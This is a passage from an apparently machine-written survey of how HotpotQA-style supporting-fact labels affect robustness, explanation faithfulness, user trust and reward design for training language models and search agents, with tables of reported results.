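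The labels did not make either model consistently more robust. For the model that selects sentences, they raised scores on ordinary text by 2.4 to 9.4 points, but scores were almost the same with and without labels when the text contained a misleading sentence. Adding that sentence therefore caused a larger drop with labels on all three datasets. Judging robustness only by the size of the drop would make the labels look harmful, because the drop is larger only as a result of the higher scores on ordinary text.

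The selector seems to have learned what evidence usually looks like, but not how to reject misleading sentences that resemble it. On FEVER, it selected both the real evidence and the misleading sentence in 34% of cases without labels and 77% with them. The position of the misleading sentence also mattered. On SQuAD, the unlabelled model's F1 fell from 77.1 to 40.9 when that sentence came first, but only to 72.1 when it came last.

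Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by inserting two random Wikipedia sentences into each training text and penalising the selector for choosing them. For the selecting model with evidence labels, the drop that misleading sentences caused on FEVER shrank from 8.8 points to 3.9, with almost no change in the model's ordinary score. The random sentences were unrelated to the misleading ones used in the test, so the model can't have learned to recognise a particular kind of fake. This agrees with Jiang and Bansal's finding that supporting-fact labels helped both of their models once the training data included fake paragraphs.

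No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Ho and colleagues' four-way comparison with a current language model. Recent studies mostly train models on written explanations instead of marked evidence, with mixed results. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) reports that such training improved performance on unseen tasks more than training on answers alone, especially for smaller models. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025), Zhu, Xu and colleagues found that training on explanations sometimes made models less accurate and sometimes more reliable, depending on task difficulty.

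## Whether predicted supporting facts explain the answer

A user who sees the answer "Malfunkshun" above five sentences about Andrew Wood and his bands may conclude that the sentences prove the answer and that the system used them to produce it. Either conclusion can be true without the other. A model may answer from memory and display good evidence it never used, or it may base its answer on a displayed sentence that doesn't support it.

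### Convincing and faithful explanations

An explanation is convincing if it leads people to accept the answer, and faithful if it reports what the model used to produce the answer. *QED* (Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020) defines a faithful explanation as one where changing the explanation causes a corresponding change in the answer. An explanation without this causal link can still look like a justification, and *QED* places the explanations from its own trained models in this weaker category.

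Joint training does not link the answer to the selected sentences, because its loss compares the answer with the gold answer and the selected sentences with the gold sentences, but never the answer with the selected sentences. A low loss therefore guarantees only that each output resembles what people chose. The labels also cover only correct answers, so training includes no examples of the evidence behind a wrong answer, which is what a user needs to see when the system is mistaken.

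Many users assume that explanations are faithful accounts of how a model reached its answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 16 people to think aloud while they answered questions with ChatGPT. Nine considered its explanations at least somewhat faithful, in some cases because it cited sources. Three people who knew a lot about language models disagreed, and one said ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

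How much faithfulness matters depends on what the explanation is for. A developer checking whether a system relies on a shortcut needs a faithful explanation, but someone who only wants to know whether Malfunkshun is the right band needs evidence they can check, whether or not the model used it.

### Facts used but not shown, and facts shown but not used

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020), in *F1 is Not Enough!*, examined the outputs of HotpotQA's original model and of the stronger reader from GoldEn Retriever. Both models took some answers from sentences they did not display, which the paper calls silent facts. Both also displayed some sentences that had nothing to do with the answer, which it calls unused facts. A few of these did not mention anything named in the question.

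Supporting-fact F1 can miss both faults because it compares the displayed sentences only with the gold ones. Suppose a system answers "Malfunkshun" and displays sentences 4, 6 and 7 of the Mother Love Bone example. All three are among the five gold sentences, so precision is 1, recall is 3/5 and F1 is 0.75. Joint F1 is also 0.75, since the answer is correct. But all three come from the article on Mother Love Bone and none mentions Malfunkshun, so the user can't check the answer against them.

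F1 can also give a low score to useful evidence. If the system wrongly answers "Pearl Jam" and displays sentence 3, it scores zero for both the answer and the evidence. But a careful reader could spot the mistake from that sentence, because it describes a member of Pearl Jam compiling another band's songs.

### Two scores for answer-evidence coupling

Schuff and colleagues proposed two scores that measure how closely the displayed evidence is tied to the answer. Neither needs gold labels, so both also work when the answer is wrong.

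For the fact-removal score, they delete up to $k$ of the displayed sentences, starting with the one the model rates as most relevant, and run the model again. The share of answers that change is $c_{\text{rel}}(k)$. They then do the same with sentences that the model did not display, which gives $c_{\text{irr}}(k)$. With $k=4$, the GoldEn Retriever reader, which served as their baseline, changed 77.06% of its answers in the first case and 16.39% in the second:

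$$\text{FARM}(4) = \frac{c_{\text{rel}}(4)}{1 + c_{\text{irr}}(4)} = \frac{0.7706}{1 + 0.1639} \approx 0.662$$

Almost 23% of the answers stayed the same when sentences predicted to support them were removed, though redundant text elsewhere may account for some of these. About one answer in six changed when sentences the model had classified as irrelevant were removed.

The answer-location score depends on where the model finds its answer. Let $A$ be the number of answers, $I$ the number inside the displayed sentences and $O$ the number in other sentences. For the baseline, these shares were 67.48% and 11.55%:

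$$\text{LocA} = \frac{I/A}{1 + O/A} = \frac{0.6748}{1 + 0.1155} \approx 0.605$$

The other 21% of answers belong to neither group. Some of them come from article titles, which HotpotQA never labels as supporting facts.

A high value on either score does not prove that a model linked the facts. If a system copies answers from the text, deleting the only sentence that names Malfunkshun will change its answer, even if it found that sentence by a shortcut. A system could also easily inflate the answer-location score by displaying every sentence as evidence, because its answer would then never fall outside that evidence.

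### Making the answer depend on the displayed facts

Schuff and colleagues tried two ways of improving the baseline. Their Select & Forget model first selects the supporting facts, then replaces its internal representations of all other sentences with zeros and predicts the answer from what remains. This filtering is meant to make the displayed sentences the source of the answer, whereas earlier systems filtered text to improve accuracy.

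Their other method keeps the baseline's structure and adds a term to the loss. The table shows the results on HotpotQA's development questions in the distractor setting, with their run of HotpotQA's original model in the first row:

| Model | Answer F1 | Supporting-fact F1 | Joint F1 | Fact-removal score | Answer-location score | Answers outside the displayed facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
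| Original HotpotQA model | 57.29 | 68.02 | 41.12 | 50.1 | 44.8 | 22.60% |
| Baseline | 63.76 | 79.34 | 52.51 | 66.2 | 60.5 | 11.55% |
| Select & Forget | 59.99 | 80.07 | 50.71 | 75.5 | 70.6 | 1.53% |
| Added loss term | 63.56 | 75.60 | 49.66 | 73.3 | 67.9 | 6.89% |
| Both methods | 60.60 | 77.53 | 48.99 | 76.6 | 75.6 | 1.01% |

Select & Forget cut the share of answers outside the displayed facts from 11.55% to 1.53%, but answer F1 fell by almost four points. The share of answers inside the displayed facts rose by only 4.2 points, from 67.48% to 71.68%. The share in neither group, which includes answers from titles, therefore rose by 5.8 points.

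Select & Forget also doesn't fully separate the sentences it selects from those it discards. The network processes the whole text before discarding anything, and its layers mix information between sentences, so the representation of a selected sentence can still contain information from a discarded one. When Schuff and colleagues deleted sentences the model had not selected, 13.91% of its answers changed. Some of these answers may have changed because deleting text can also alter which sentences the model selects.

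The added loss term assigns a cost to each combination of answer and evidence. If $p_a$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer and $p_e$ the probability it gives to the gold facts, the term is

$$J = p_a(1-p_e)\,c_1 + (1-p_a)\big[\,p_e\,c_2 + (1-p_e)\,c_3\,\big]$$

A correct answer with gold facts costs nothing. After 100 trial runs, Schuff and colleagues settled on these costs for the other combinations:

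| | Gold facts | Other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0 | $c_1 = 4.96$ |
| Wrong answer | $c_2 = 2.02$ | $c_3 = 3.10$ |

For example, if $p_a$ is 0.8 and $p_e$ is 0.5, the term is about 2.50. If $p_e$ rises to 0.9, it falls to 0.82.

The penalties Schuff and colleagues chose don't fully address their own objection, which was that ordinary training favours the gold facts even when other sentences would better explain the model's answer. These penalties are still lower for a wrong answer with gold facts than for a wrong answer with other sentences. The largest penalty is for correct answers without gold evidence, so the term mostly discourages lucky guesses.

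The loss term left answer F1 almost unchanged, but it made the model display more sentences as supporting facts. Recall of gold facts rose from 85.26 to 93.26 while precision fell from 78.01 to 66.79, so supporting-fact F1 fell from 79.34 to 75.60. Displaying more text makes the answer more likely to be in it, which accounts for part of the better answer-location score. The tuning probably contributed too, since Schuff and colleagues chose the costs that put the most answers inside the displayed facts.

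HotpotQA ranks systems by joint F1, and the baseline had a higher joint F1 than all three new versions. The version with both methods had the lowest joint F1 of the three and the highest coupling scores.

### Whether people could judge these systems better

To find out which scores matter to users, Schuff and colleagues showed 25 HotpotQA questions to 40 people. Each person saw answers and evidence from one of four sources (the baseline, Select & Forget, the model with the loss term, or the gold labels) and decided whether each answer was correct. The researchers left out responses from people who already knew the answer or who took less than 15 seconds or more than five minutes.

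| Change from the baseline | Correct judgements | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Added loss term | +10.79 points | −6.43 points |
| Select & Forget | +9.17 points | −9.25 points |

These results are promising but uncertain. Each condition had about ten people, and Schuff and colleagues report no significance tests. The groups also saw different wrong answers, and some mistakes are easier to spot than others. People underestimated the accuracy of Select & Forget by 6.40 points and overestimated the baseline's by 2.93. They may therefore have accepted fewer wrong answers from Select & Forget partly because they were more sceptical of it, although scepticism alone would not have raised the share of correct judgements.

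Schuff and colleagues also conclude that their scores predict people's behaviour better than F1 does. They ranked the systems by each automatic score and by each human measure, then looked for pairs of rankings that matched or were exact opposites. Systems with higher fact-removal and answer-location scores had fewer false acceptances. Systems with higher answer F1 had more, so choosing a system by F1 would have selected the one with the most false acceptances.

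A ranking of even four conditions would be weak evidence, and this one evidently covers only the three models. The gold condition has perfect answers and no false acceptances, so including it would have broken the match with answer F1. Three items can be ordered in only six ways, so two unrelated rankings will match or be exact opposites one time in three. Schuff and colleagues compared 19 automatic scores with 10 human measures, and 62 of the 190 pairs matched or were opposites, about the 63 expected by chance. The study gives good reasons to doubt that F1 measures explanation, but its rankings can't establish that the new scores measure it better.

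### Whether evidence helps people catch wrong answers

Larger studies have tested whether people judge answers better when they see evidence. *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) used answers from a system with DPR's retriever and reader. Half of the answers were wrong. The study hired 75 Mechanical Turk workers for each of seven conditions. Each worker judged 40 answers, earning 15 cents for accepting a correct one and losing 15 cents for accepting a wrong one.

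A voice assistant read the answer aloud in five of the conditions. With the answer alone, workers made the right decision 57.2% of the time. Adding the system's confidence score, corrected to make it more reliable, raised this to 68.1%. Adding a Wikipedia sentence that contained the answer raised it to 75.6%, and the share of wrong answers workers accepted fell from 40% to 34%.

The best amount of evidence depended on whether workers read or heard it. With a whole paragraph, workers decided correctly 77.6% of the time when they read it on a screen but only 70.4% of the time when they heard it read aloud, and most listeners found it too long. González and colleagues removed questions that the system answered correctly but with evidence that did not support the answer. A real system would sometimes show such evidence, so the benefit may be smaller in practice.

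Plausible text on the right subject caused 60 to 65% of the workers' errors. For example, when asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the system answered "Saint Anthony of Padua" and showed a sentence about his birth name and religious order that didn't mention adoption. Another 30 to 35% of errors involved evidence that repeated the question's words. When asked how many teams are in baseball's National League, the system answered "30" and showed a sentence saying that 30 teams play in the National League and the American League, 15 in each. Word matching can therefore mislead people as well as models.

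More detailed explanations don't necessarily help much more. A QED explanation starts with a sentence that implies the answer, then marks which phrases in the question and the sentence refer to the same thing. For the question of who wrote the film *Howl's Moving Castle*, the explanation links the film in the question to the title in the sentence. The remaining step is to infer that whoever "wrote and directed" the film wrote it.

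Lamm and colleagues tested these explanations with 354 people, who judged highlighted answers in passages:

| Highlighted besides the answer | All judgements correct | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.5% | 90.4% |
| The sentence with the answer | 69.7% | 92.4% |
| The sentence and the matching phrases | 70.2% | 90.6% |

Half of the answers were wrong, so these figures imply that people caught about 45% of the wrong answers without an explanation and 50% with a full one. This improvement held in a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and questions, but full explanations also made people slightly worse at recognising correct answers. The added detail seems to have made them a little more suspicious of all answers, right or wrong. They still trusted the answers far too much, accepting about 71% of them even though they had been told that about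 half were wrong.

The researchers wrote the explanations by hand to imitate an ideal system, so current QED models would probably achieve a smaller gain in correct judgements than the 2.7 points reported. Participants also saw the whole passage in every condition, so the highlighting could add less than in the study by González and colleagues.

### Confidence without better judgement

Evidence can make people surer of their decisions without making the decisions better. Three studies measured both effects.

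*What Else Do I Need to Know?* (Goyal, Briakou and colleagues, 2023) used HotpotQA itself. One question was which non-Swedish actress starred in *The Light Between Oceans*. The model answered "Alicia Vikander" from a paragraph about the film. Users can't tell from that paragraph that Vikander is Swedish, so the researchers also gave some participants the other gold paragraph. Each participant judged ten answers, three of which were wrong.

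Goyal and colleagues used only questions for which adding the other paragraph did not change the model's answer. The paragraph still helped people reject wrong answers, and they accepted correct ones about 88% of the time with or without it. Evidence can therefore help people check a model's answer even if the answer does not depend on it.

Another group in the same study saw both paragraphs with the gold supporting facts highlighted. The highlighting did not reduce their acceptance of wrong answers any further than the paragraphs alone did, nor did it make them less overconfident. This comparison directly tests whether sentence labels help users, but with 95 people in four groups, it could have missed a small benefit.

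Kim and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with 308 people after their think-aloud study. Participants answered difficult yes/no or two-option questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Its answers came with three links to sources, a written explanation, both or neither. The sources were real and mostly accurate.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to check facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. Of the extracted facts, 30% were wrong. Participants could consult either the full article, three passages chosen by word matching, or an explanation written by a language model. Irons and colleagues report how often people accepted the answers and how often their judgements were correct. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, the share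 of wrong answers accepted is

$$\frac{\text{acceptance} - \text{accuracy} + 0.3}{0.6}$$

With the written explanation, acceptance was 86.5% and accuracy 80.8%, which gives 59.5%. The table compares the three studies:

| Study | Comparison | Wrong answers accepted | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | One gold paragraph → both | 61% → 47% | 3.55 → 3.89 out of 5 |
| Kim and colleagues | Answer alone → with sources | 78.2% → 68.2% | 4.92 → 5.43 out of 7 |
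| Kim and colleagues | Answer alone → with an explanation | 78.2% → 82.8% | 4.92 → 5.47 out of 7 |
| Irons and colleagues | Full article → three passages | about 26% → 19% | 4.1 → 4.2 out of 5 |
| Irons and colleagues | Full article → explanation | about 26% → 60% | 4.1 → 4.2 out of 5 |

The confidence figures are for mistaken judgements in the first study, for questions that Theta got wrong in the second, and for all judgements in the third. The increase in the first study is tentative, because its p-value of 0.03 is above the stricter threshold of 0.01 that Goyal and colleagues set to allow for multiple tests.

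Source text led people to accept fewer wrong answers in both recent studies, while written explanations led them to accept more. Their confidence did not reflect this difference. It rose by about half a point with either kind of support in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, and it hardly changed in the study by Irons and colleagues, although people given the explanation accepted three times as many wrong answers as those given the passages.

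Overall accuracy can also hide the problem. Most answers in the study by Irons and colleagues were right, so a group that accepted nearly all of them could still score well. The groups judged 85.7% of answers correctly with the full article, 83.1% with passages and 80.8% with explanations, and these differences were not statistically significant. Explanations also saved time. Correct judgements took an average of 25 seconds with explanations, 33 with passages and 46 with the article.

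The explanations had an unusual advantage in persuading people. The researchers instructed the language model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, though it sometimes argued against a wrong answer anyway. They also told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. Explanations that gave evidence both for and against an answer might mislead fewer people.

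Explanations can contain evidence against their own conclusion. For example, Theta wrongly answered that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Participants still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained contradictions like this, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent.

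Whether sources or explanations lead to more correct decisions depends on how reliable the system is. When Theta was wrong half the time, people shown only sources answered 52.6% of the questions correctly, and people shown only explanations answered 47.7%. If people behaved the same way with a system that was right 90% of the time, those shown explanations would answer 72.1% correctly and those shown sources 69.2%. Explanations would still be worse than sources at helping people notice the system's errors.

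### Ratings, trust and checking

Asking people whether they like an explanation is easier than testing their judgement, but it can give a different result. In the study by González and colleagues, at least 80% of workers found the additional information helpful in every condition that included it. They rated evidence read aloud as a paragraph and as a sentence almost equally, although the sentence led to significantly better decisions.

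In *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?*, Rosenthal, Bornea and colleagues (2021) labelled evidence for about 3,000 yes/no questions. Three of their annotators then rated the evidence highlighted by different models. On one dataset, they judged 58% of the highlights relevant when the model had trained on the new labels, and 32% when it had trained without evidence for yes/no questions. All three preferred passages with highlights to passages without them.

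Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the evidence increases users' confidence in the answers, but they did not test whether it helps users catch wrong answers. A relevant sentence can also be one-sided. For the question of whether chess players have to say "check", according to the passage, they usually do in informal games but rarely do in formal competitions. Highlighting either sentence alone would make a simple "yes" or "no" look better supported than it is.

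Their system's answers are also only weakly tied to the evidence it highlights. One model extracts that evidence, and another reads the whole surrounding passage to choose between "yes" and "no". When the second model read only the highlighted evidence, its F1 on the same dataset fell from 74.3 to 70.1. In Select & Forget, tying the answer more closely to the displayed evidence also made it less accurate.

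Citations in AI answers can increase trust even when they are irrelevant. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate how much they trusted each reply. Each reply had zero, one or five citations. Some people got citations to pages that matched the reply, while others got citations from earlier participants' questions. People trusted replies with random citations more than replies with none, and they trusted replies with relevant citations even more. Having five citations did not increase trust more than having one.

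Even the relevant citations were not faithful explanations, because ChatGPT wrote each reply before a web search found pages that matched it. People were unlikely to notice, since they hovered over a citation to see its address for only 193 of 1,976 replies (9.77%). Those who looked tended to trust the reply less, but they may have looked because they already had doubts.

Marking the relevant facts makes checking quicker, but it also makes answers more persuasive. In *HoT* (2025), a language model highlights facts from the question and refers back to them in its reasoning. People who saw the highlights took about 47 seconds to judge an answer, almost 25% less than people who saw the same kind of reasoning without highlights. They recognized correct answers more often, but they were also more likely to accept wrong ones.

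People who search for information themselves also often stop at the displayed answer. In *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), participants looked up health questions with different search interfaces. When an AI-written overview at the top of the results gave a wrong answer, they answered fewer questions correctly and visited few of the pages below it.

The experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that checking sources could help people avoid some wrong answers. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one source still usually gave a wrong answer, but they were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but opened none. Participants chose whether to look, so the more careful ones may have done better anyway.

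## Supporting facts in the training of large language models

HotpotQA's original model had separate outputs for the answer and the supporting facts. A language model writes both in a single text, so its training uses the labels differently. In fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce a text containing the gold evidence and answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own text, and a program rewards it for naming gold evidence and for answering correctly.

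### Writing the evidence

A model that copies out its evidence word by word can alter a sentence, or invent one to justify a wrong answer. *FiD-Ex* (Lakhotia, Paranjape and colleagues, 2020) prevents this by numbering the input sentences and having the model give the numbers instead of the text. When asked whether Sanskrit is the first language of the world, its T5 model writes "False" and the numbers of two sentences, and a program looks up the original text. The model can still choose the wrong sentence.

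They tested this on five tasks with human evidence labels. The table gives word-level evidence F1 from the version they published in 2021. The last two columns show models trained on only a quarter of the data, or on 2,000 examples for MultiRC and FEVER. Those models also took longer inputs on the first three tasks, so scores are comparable only within each pair of columns.

| Task | Sentences written out | Sentence numbers | Few examples | Few examples, after training on question answering |
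|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 47.0 | 51.1 | 52.5 | 55.7 |
| Film reviews | 29.3 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 63.2 |
| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | 14.6 | 29.8 | 46.4 | 47.6 |
| MultiRC | 67.8 | 71.9 | 69.8 | 69.2 |
| FEVER | 70.7 | 83.4 | 80.7 | 81.2 |

Sentence numbers improved the evidence on every task but had a mixed effect on answer accuracy, which rose by 8.4 points on BoolQ and fell by 3.2 on Evidence Inference. Every version was trained on evidence labels, so the experiment can't show whether the labels themselves make answers more accurate.

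The last column shows whether evidence labels from question answering help with other explanation tasks. Before the main training, the model learned to produce answers and evidence for Natural Questions and HotpotQA. This raised evidence F1 by 3.2 points on BoolQ and by about one point or less on the other datasets, except MultiRC, where it fell slightly. The 2020 version had reported a gain of 2.9 points on MultiRC. On BoolQ with all the training data, the gain shrank from 4.6 points in 2020 to 1.4 in 2021, when the model without this prior training was already much better. The prior training helps on BoolQ, but the benefit seems to depend on details of the training.

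Lakhotia and colleagues may also have limited HotpotQA's usefulness for training by turning each supporting article into a separate example with the same answer. One example for the Mother Love Bone question would therefore contain only the article on that band, which never mentions Malfunkshun, but would still have "Malfunkshun" as its answer. A model trained on such examples learns to recognise evidence, but it also learns to answer when the evidence is insufficient.

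Sentence numbers did not eliminate every error. Of 50 imperfect BoolQ explanations, two cited a sentence number that did not exist in the input. Another 22 cited adequate evidence that differed from the labels.

FiD-Ex generates its answer before the evidence, so the evidence can't influence the answer. Yavuz and colleagues trained a T5 model to generate the evidence first, and its answer F1 was about a point higher than that of the same model trained on answers alone. Gao and Marttinen (2026), in *MAVEN*, fine-tuned three larger language models on 2,000 demonstrations of selecting evidence and then answering. Scores on three benchmarks changed by between −1.5 and +0.6 points. This is weak evidence about fine-tuning on a full set of labels, because the demonstrations were meant only to teach the format and the comparison was with models that had not been fine-tuned.

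### Rewarding the evidence

In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each question. A program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. A reward that includes evidence has the general form

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \lambda R_{\text{evidence}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the evidence counts. Huang, Madala and colleagues (2025), in *RAG-RL*, give 5 points for a correct answer and up to 5 for citing the gold passages, and subtract 2 for each wrong citation:

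$$R = 5 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\hat{a}=a] + 5 \cdot \text{recall} - 2\,n_{\text{wrong}}$$

They also score the format, which the example below leaves out. Their training method, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

A positive advantage $A_i$ makes an attempt more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose a model makes four attempts at the Mother Love Bone question:

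| Answer | Passages cited | Answer reward | Advantage | Combined reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunkshun | both gold passages | 5 | +1.00 | 10 | +1.39 |
| Malfunkshun (a lucky guess) | one distractor | 5 | +1.00 | 3 | −0.23 |
| Pearl Jam | both gold passages | 0 | −1.00 | 5 | +0.23 |
| Pearl Jam | one distractor | 0 | −1.00 | −2 | −1.39 |

Training with the answer reward alone encourages the correct guess as much as the supported answer. The combined reward discourages the guess, but it also slightly encourages a wrong answer with good citations, which scores higher than the correct guess.

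Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026), in *LongRLVR*, avoid this by paying most of the evidence reward only when the answer is correct. If $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $F$ measures overlap with the gold evidence, their reward is

$$R = r + 0.1F + 0.9\,rF$$

A fully supported answer scores 2, a correct answer without any gold evidence scores 1, and a wrong answer with perfect evidence scores 0.1.

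Neither formula measures whether the answer came from the cited passages. A model that answers "Malfunkshun" from memory and then selects the two gold passages gets the maximum score, just as it would have had a low loss in joint training.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, with about 5,000 questions from each dataset. It had to answer from a mixture of gold passages and distractors:

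| Dataset | Answer F1, before and after | Citation F1, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 60.7 → 66.0 | 36.5 → 73.9 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 48.7 → 68.0 | 40.2 → 77.1 |
| MuSiQue | 25.9 → 40.9 | 25.4 → 53.1 |

No version was trained with only the answer reward, so that reward alone could explain the gains in answer F1. The untrained model reached 43.4 F1 on MuSiQue when only the best of 32 attempts counted, which suggests that training partly made existing abilities more reliable. Gold labels also made it possible to build easy training examples with almost no distractors, because they identify which passages to keep. When half of the training questions were of this kind, answer F1 on MuSiQue rose further, to 47.2.

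### Long-context models with and without the reward

A long-context model receives a very long text and has to find the evidence in it. Chen and colleagues argue that an answer reward teaches this too slowly. Suppose a question needs $n$ passages, the model selects each with probability $p$ independently, and it answers correctly only if it has them all. The strength with which the answer reward pushes the model to select a particular passage is

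$$p(1-p)\,p^{\,n-1}$$

because selecting that passage pays off only if the model has also selected all the others. A reward of one point per gold passage adds a push of $p(1-p)$, whatever else the model has selected. With $p = 0.1$, this is 0.09, compared with 0.009 from the answer reward for two passages and 0.00009 for four. The argument is weaker for questions that a model can answer by a shortcut or from memory, since it can then earn the answer reward without the full evidence.

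Two studies trained the same models with and without an evidence reward. Chen and colleagues used 46,000 questions about books, scientific papers and code. A language model wrote the questions and marked the evidence, so these are pseudo-labels. Gao and Marttinen used 9,000 questions, 3,000 from Chen and colleagues and the rest from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. Both studies tested on benchmarks that were not in the training data. Each cell shows the score with the answer reward alone, then with the evidence reward added:

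| Study | Model | RULER | LongBench v2 | LongReason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 67.8 → 80.3 | 32.4 → 36.2 | 49.6 → 53.2 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 66.9 → 78.7 | 32.4 → 38.6 | 69.3 → 79.2 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B-1M | 73.2 → 88.9 | 39.8 → 46.5 | 72.3 → 78.4 |
| Gao and Marttinen | Llama-3.1-8B | 81.9 → 82.6 | 32.0 → 33.0 | 49.5 → 50.6 |
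| Gao and Marttinen | Qwen2.5-14B | 79.9 → 81.8 | 38.8 → 40.1 | 66.3 → 67.6 |
| Gao and Marttinen | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 84.8 → 87.0 | 43.5 → 44.6 | 80.9 → 82.4 |

The evidence reward raised scores in all 18 comparisons, by 3.6 to 15.7 points in the first study and 0.7 to 2.2 in the second. The studies used different parts of RULER, but the difference in gains is just as clear on LongBench v2. Chen and colleagues had five times as many questions and a different reward formula, and either could explain their larger gains.

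The smaller gains are also the most relevant to HotpotQA's labels, but the evidence reward may not explain all of them. Gao and Marttinen told the model with that reward to name its evidence, while they told the answer-only model just to answer. Naming the evidence may have helped even without the reward.

Both studies found that the reward improved evidence selection. On Chen and colleagues' training data, the share of gold evidence found soon levelled off for the answer-only model but kept rising for the model trained with the evidence reward. In Gao and Marttinen's study, the model also covered more of the gold evidence but still kept many distractors.

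When Chen and colleagues rewarded only the evidence, scores on LongBench v2 rose quickly at first but later declined, so evidence alone was not a sufficient goal. The quality of the training examples also mattered. With the evidence reward, Qwen2.5-7B-1M scored 38.6 after training on the best-rated questions and 34.8 after training on the worst-rated. Both scores were higher than the 32.4 from answer-only training on the best-rated questions.

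#### A reward that doesn't need gold evidence

Gao and Marttinen's own method, MAVEN, did better than rewarding overlap with gold evidence. The model builds a list of evidence, which it can add to or delete from. A second, fixed language model then measures how much the list $E$ helps it predict the gold answer to question $Q$:

$$V(Q,E) = \frac{\ell(Q,\varnothing) - \ell(Q,E)}{\ell(Q,\varnothing)}$$

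Here $\ell$ is the second model's average loss on the words of the answer, and $\varnothing$ is an empty list. Suppose the loss is 4.0 without evidence, 0.8 with two passages and 3.2 with just the first. The value is 0.8 for the pair and 0.2 for the first passage alone, so the second is credited with 0.6. MAVEN also rewards the model for deleting misleading passages and for linking two passages that help more together than separately.

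This method scored 1.7 to 5.0 points higher than the gold-evidence reward across the three models and benchmarks. Its reward needs only gold answers, although Gao and Marttinen used gold evidence to build the long texts and to remove questions that one passage could answer. Their result suggests that rewarding evidence by its overlap with a fixed list is fairly crude, because this ignores the order in which a model finds and revises the evidence.

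### Search agents with and without the reward

A search agent decides what to search for, often several times, before it answers. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained such agents on Natural Questions and HotpotQA in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*. In one version, an attempt with a wrong answer earned a reward of 0.1 if the retrieved text contained the correct answer.

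Han, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Can David Beat Goliath?*, trained a much smaller agent on 5,276 HotpotQA questions. Half of the agent's reward depended on its answer and half on the share of gold documents it retrieved. The table gives exact-match scores without and with the retrieval reward. PPO is another training method. The averages cover seven datasets for Jin and colleagues and six for Han and colleagues.

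| Agent | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, 3 billion parameters, PPO | 37.1 → 32.6 | 38.7 → 33.0 | 15.0 → 10.4 | 38.9 → 34.0 |
| Jin and colleagues, 3 billion, GRPO | 37.2 → 37.9 | 38.3 → 37.8 | 14.8 → 14.2 | 38.2 → 38.5 |
| Jin and colleagues, 7 billion, PPO | 43.6 → 43.6 | 41.2 → 40.2 | 18.7 → 18.0 | 43.4 → 41.9 |
| Jin and colleagues, 7 billion, GRPO | 41.2 → 41.6 | 40.4 → 37.5 | 18.0 → 16.4 | 42.0 → 41.0 |
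| Han and colleagues, 1.5 billion, GRPO | 20.8 → 23.3 | 22.0 → 24.4 | 4.5 → 5.8 | 16.5 → 20.0 |

Jin and colleagues found that training agents with only an answer reward worked about as well as adding a retrieval reward, or better. The retrieval reward lowered the score every time on 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, which the agents had not trained on. The researchers conclude that the answer reward is enough to teach an agent to write good queries.

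Their reward checked for the answer rather than the gold evidence, so their result isn't direct evidence against gold labels. For the Radiohead question, an agent would get no reward for finding the article on Radiohead, because it doesn't contain Thom Yorke's date of birth. *SEEDS* (2026) describes a reward that counts every article with a HotpotQA supporting fact as a correct find, even if the article lacks the answer.

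Han and colleagues did reward the whole set of gold documents, and accuracy rose on all six datasets. It rose by 9.0 points on BamTwoogle, a small handwritten set, which raised the average considerably, and by 1.3 to 4.0 points on the others. The team also trained under much tighter limits, with only 144 attempts per training step. A weak agent with few attempts rarely answers a hard question correctly, so it learns little from the answer reward. Han and colleagues expect smaller benefits when an agent has more attempts. The two studies differ in agent size, number of attempts and type of reward, so we can't tell from them which of these matters most.

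The labels don't have to come from people. Han and colleagues also sampled chains of linked Wikipedia articles and had a small language model write a question for each chain, so that the chain itself was the evidence. Average exact match was similar to training on HotpotQA's human labels:

| Agent | HotpotQA's labels | Constructed evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.7 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22.0 | 22.6 |
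| Llama-3.2-1B | 11.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 8.6 | 10.2 |

Both the questions and the labels differed, and 45% of the constructed questions needed at least three articles. Still, the result agrees with the experiments on retrievers, where cheaper labels often replaced human labels with little loss.

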